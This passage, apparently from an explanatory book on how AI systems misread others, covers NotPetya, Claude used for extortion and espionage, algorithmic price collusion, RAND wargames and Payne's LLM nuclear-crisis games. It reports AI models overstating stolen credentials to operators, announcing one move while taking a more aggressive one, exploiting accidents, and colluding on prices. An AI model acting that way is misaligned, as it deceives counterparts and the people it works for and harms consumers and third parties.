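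Real people are less reliable than this. Jones and Bergen's judges usually mistook the best-disguised model for the human, so a person may be no better than the AI at telling whether a counterpart is what it seems. A manager at the café is more likely to know how much harm a leak of the purchase records would do, and can decide whether to take the risk. But managers have limited time, and an attacker could use it up by sending thousands of doubtful cases. The AI should refer the cases with the most money at stake to a manager and walk away from the rest. While it waits for an answer, it can still take steps that don't commit it to anything, such as asking the importer for a written quote.

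## What has happened when automated systems were misread?

If the café's AI misjudges an importer, the café loses at most a few hundred pounds. In 2017, many companies had to decide within hours whether a program that had locked their computers came from someone who would unlock them for money. Other misreadings have involved pricing scripts, programs that learned to set prices, and simulated wars.

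### A ransom note that nobody could honour

On 27 June 2017, a program later known as NotPetya began showing a demand for $300 in bitcoin on computers at businesses in Ukraine, Russia and Western Europe. The note told victims to pay, then email an "installation ID" from the screen to get a key. The program looked like an earlier extortion program called Petya, and *Schroedinger's Pet(ya)* (2017), the first report on it by the security company Kaspersky, described a new wave of ransomware. The next day Kaspersky added a warning that the attackers couldn't unlock the disks even for victims who paid.

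In earlier versions of Petya, the installation ID contained the information needed to recover the victim's key, in a form that only the attackers' private key could read. Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* explains that NotPetya filled the ID with random data instead, so nobody could work out a key from it. Kaspersky also found that the program had no way of saving the ID, so the attackers could not have built a table matching each ID to a key, a possibility one reader had raised.

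Suiche independently reached the same conclusion in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware*. A wiper is a program meant to destroy data, whereas ransomware is meant to make money. Suiche thought the ransom note was a lure for the media.

Victims also lost their only way to reach the attackers when the German email provider Posteo closed the address in the note on the day of the attack. IBTimes India reported that victims wouldn't have recovered the files on their locked disks even if they had reached the attackers.

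Victims paid only about $10,000 in the first days. The total damage was more than $10 billion, according to a White House assessment reported by Wired. The British and American governments later blamed the Russian military. At $300 a computer, paying was a cheap mistake, but it would have been much worse for a company to delay rebuilding its systems while it waited for a key.

Victims often test an extortionist by asking them to unlock one file. In July, somebody offered to sell a NotPetya private key for 100 bitcoins, and decrypted a file for reporters at the news site Motherboard as proof. The key could unlock individual files, which NotPetya had encrypted by a separate method, but the seller said in the offer that it wouldn't work on boot disks, which computers need to start up. A victim who asked for one file could have got it back and still had a computer that wouldn't start, so the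 test has to cover whatever the victim most needs to recover.

Kaspersky worked out what the program did within about a day by reading its code. Few victims could have done this themselves, but any of them could have waited a day for a security company's analysis.

### Extortion run by AI agents

An AI agent can now do much of an extortionist's work, but there may still be a person behind it who can make a deal. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped decide which data to take, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes, some of which demanded more than $500,000.

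The party to negotiate with was the criminal, who could lower the price or drop the demand, even if a victim reading one of these notes might have pictured a gang with its own accountant. But the criminal was selling a promise not to publish the data, and a victim can't check that every copy is gone, so the last of the five conditions for a deal was missing.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. The group wanted information and made no demands. Claude could have read an offer from a defender, but only the people directing it could have accepted one, and they had little reason to.

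Claude also sometimes told its operators that it had obtained working passwords when it hadn't, or presented public information as secret. An AI agent running an extortion could make the same mistake about what it has stolen, and its principal might repeat the claim in good faith. A victim should therefore ask for a sample of the data before believing either of them.

### The $23 million textbook

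In 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley tried to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen says in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he first took the prices of the new copies for a joke by a graduate student with too much time. When he reloaded the page the next day, both had risen to nearly $2.8 million.

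Eisen kept checking and found two rules. About once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684,

which is a rise of about 27%. By the end of Eisen's second day, bordeebook's copy was $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds give

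$3,536,675.57 × 1.2684<sup>8</sup> ≈ $23.7 million,

and the price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93.

Any two rules like this will push prices up forever if the product of their multipliers is above 1. If both sellers had used 0.9983, prices would have fallen by about a third of a percent each round.

Profnath's rule makes sense because it keeps the seller's price just below its competitor's. Eisen's best guess was that bordeebook didn't own the book. If somebody ordered a copy, bordeebook would have to buy one from profnath, so it needed to charge more. It could rely on its much larger number of good reviews to attract buyers. Each owner probably had a sensible goal, but neither had set an upper limit on the price.

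On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed. Soon afterwards bordeebook's price fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's. One person's correction was therefore enough to bring both prices down, and bordeebook's script may have kept running with nobody checking it. Starting from $134.97, bordeebook's price would take 51 rounds under the same two rules to pass $23 million again. If the first spiral began at an ordinary price, it had probably been running for weeks.

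An AI selling the same book could have made a worse mistake than Eisen's by concluding that the two sellers were cooperating to raise prices and trying to join in. Each seller reliably responded to the other, and profnath raised its price after each rise by bordeebook. But dividing one price by the other on two different days would have shown the same ratio to six decimal places, and the prices made no sense for anyone hoping to sell a book. Both sellers had thousands of recent customer ratings, so the AI could have contacted real businesses, but a message on the price list would not have reached anyone.

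### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

Nobody wrote a rule telling the programs in Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, how to respond to a competitor. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how much profit it expects in the long run from each price in each situation. After every round, it updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

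new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, usually 0.95, is the weight it gives to the future. The program mostly charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often as time passes.

Two such programs sold similar products that each cost 1 to make. They could choose from 15 prices, and each remembered only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15, or 225, possible situations. With ordinary competition, both would charge about 1.47. The price that would earn them the most together was about 1.9. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the result as

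Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A Δ of 0 means full competition, and a Δ of 1 means the programs did as well as a single monopolist would. The average Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9, even though the programs couldn't exchange messages and had no instructions to cooperate.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round and watched how the other responded. If both had been charging 1.78, the other typically cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both then raised their prices, usually returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the first program's long-run profits by 3–4% on average.

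A competitor that had seen only part of this pattern could easily misread it. Suppose the poster shop cuts its price once, and the rival responds with a cut of 13%. If the shop's AI takes this for the start of a price war and keeps cutting, it will never find out that the rival would have raised its price again within a week. This would be a miss in the sense of the last section, except that customers would benefit from it. The AI would only have to return to its old price and wait a few rounds to avoid the mistake. A script that undercuts by a penny would also follow the price back up, but it wouldn't have cut its price by 13% first.

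### Is it a strategy or an accident of training?

High prices don't prove that a program has learned to punish price cuts. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that learning programs could keep prices high even with no memory of past rounds. These programs couldn't punish price cuts, so they had probably just failed to learn the best strategy. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) allows for both explanations when it describes the concern as algorithms that "exhibit or even sustain" high prices.

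Calvano and colleagues tested whether their pricing programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. They did this by removing or weakening what punishment requires. When the programs had no memory, prices were close to competitive. When the weight on future profits was lowered to 0.35, which made later punishment matter much less, the extra profit fell from over 80% to 16%. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which would not be expected if they were simply drifting back to their usual prices.

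The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed in 2021 that the way pricing programs learn strongly affects the prices they set. Programs that learned only from the prices they had charged kept prices high, while those that also calculated what other prices would have earned came much closer to competition. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the important difference was whether programs explored at random or mechanically, and that those exploring at random did learn to collude.

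The tests on memory and patience are good evidence that high prices in the 2020 experiment depended on punishment. They don't show that the pricing programs shops use behave this way. With mid-range settings, the 2020 programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour. Prices started to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open problem.

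Even if the strategy is real, the finished program is only a table with a response for each of 225 situations. Like the thermostat, it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition unless we include the process that produced it. A competitor can therefore coordinate with the program through prices, but can't negotiate an arrangement that isn't already in the table.

### When language models set the prices

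*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models in a similar market quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, without needing 850,000 rounds of practice. Each model saw both firms' past prices and its own sales, and had plain-language instructions to maximise its firm's long-term profit. The instructions didn't mention cooperating, retaliating or avoiding price wars, or that the competitor was a program. An August 2026 version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

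Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could sell more. The first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

The models also wrote down their reasoning, which often mentioned the danger of a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the model's reasoning with a passage from another session in favour of avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence that the reasoning affected prices than an explanation given afterwards, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

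Real sellers differ more than two copies of one model do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient agent has more to gain from an immediate price cut. But Fish and colleagues found that their main result held when the two firms used different pricing programs.

A language model's prices may look just like those set by one of Calvano and colleagues' tables, since both respond to low prices with low prices for a while and then raise them again. But the model could understand a written proposal if it had a way to receive one, so anyone who saw only its prices could easily underestimate it as a negotiator. Proposing a price agreement to it would still be as legally risky as Trod's email to GB eye. Using a model doesn't excuse the seller either, and Fish and colleagues quote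 a US Justice Department official who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### Would a machine recognise restraint?

A misread signal in a military crisis could kill people. The American research organisation RAND explored this danger in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), using a wargame in which people commanded forces that included autonomous weapons. The lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the scenario in an interview for RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the leading power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Every side had autonomous systems.

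Players changed how much freedom their machines had to act in order to show resolve. The machines' speed also led to unintended escalation. Wong had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but the fighting later killed people, and "it was a different game after that".

The RAND report concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate, though it lists this as an implication of the study rather than a result of the game. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a RAND commentary by Burgess Laird, who co-wrote the report, explains how this could happen. If one side slows its attacks to make room for talks, a weapon programmed to use every tactical opening may treat the pause as a chance to advance. The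 side that paused would then be attacked, and might reasonably decide that its opponent had rejected peace, even if its opponent's leaders had never heard about the pause.

RAND calls the study exploratory, and one game about an imagined future can show that such a mistake is possible but not how likely it is. Other games have given more reassuring results. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games from 2023 in which players were unsure how much AI a rival power was using, and the level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. But those games tested how people respond to a rival that uses AI, while Laird is concerned about machines that respond by themselves. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) argues that drones can limit escalation. This fits Wong's account of a game that changed once people died, since shooting down a drone kills no pilot.

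A commander can reduce the danger by finding out in advance which of the other side's forces can recognise a pause, and by sending the signal directly to people who can give those forces new orders. This takes time, and autonomous weapons may act too quickly to allow it.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) let language models make the decisions themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players announced what they would do, then privately chose their actual move from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned higher numbers to more aggressive moves, but the models couldn't see the numbers.

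The table compares Claude's announcements with its actions.

| Level of the move | Did what it announced | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200–500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

An opponent that judged Claude by its small moves would have trusted it just when its announcements became unreliable. The opponents had a record in memory of the gaps between what Claude announced and what it did, but they failed to adapt. A supplier exploits the same mistake when it delivers small orders, then takes the money for a large one and doesn't deliver it.

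GPT-5.2 was misread in the opposite direction. In games with no deadline, it usually said it would show restraint and then did, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. It lost all four of those games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight. In one, Claude was well ahead with two turns left and wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat suggested "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a full nuclear strike and won.

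Claude's forecast failed for the same reason as a forecast based on the café's forty punctual deliveries. GPT-5.2 had held back while it still had time to recover, which was little evidence of what it would do when it was about to lose for good. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to GPT-5.2's change in behavior.

After a nuclear threat or attack in these games, the other side reduced its aggression only 25% of the time. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that the games provide data only about language models, not about what human leaders would do. That objection matters less to an AI whose counterpart may be a language model, but 21 games with invented rules are still weak evidence of how such a model would behave in a real crisis.

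Payne also added accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Only the player whose move was replaced knew it was unintended, so the opponent saw a deliberate attack, and some players decided to take advantage of this. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that Claude might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and saw this as an opportunity.

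A player could say that an attack was an accident, but a player who attacked on purpose could say the same, so a concession would be more convincing. The list of moves included eight kinds of concession, starting with a minimal one, but no model chose any of them in any of the 21 games.
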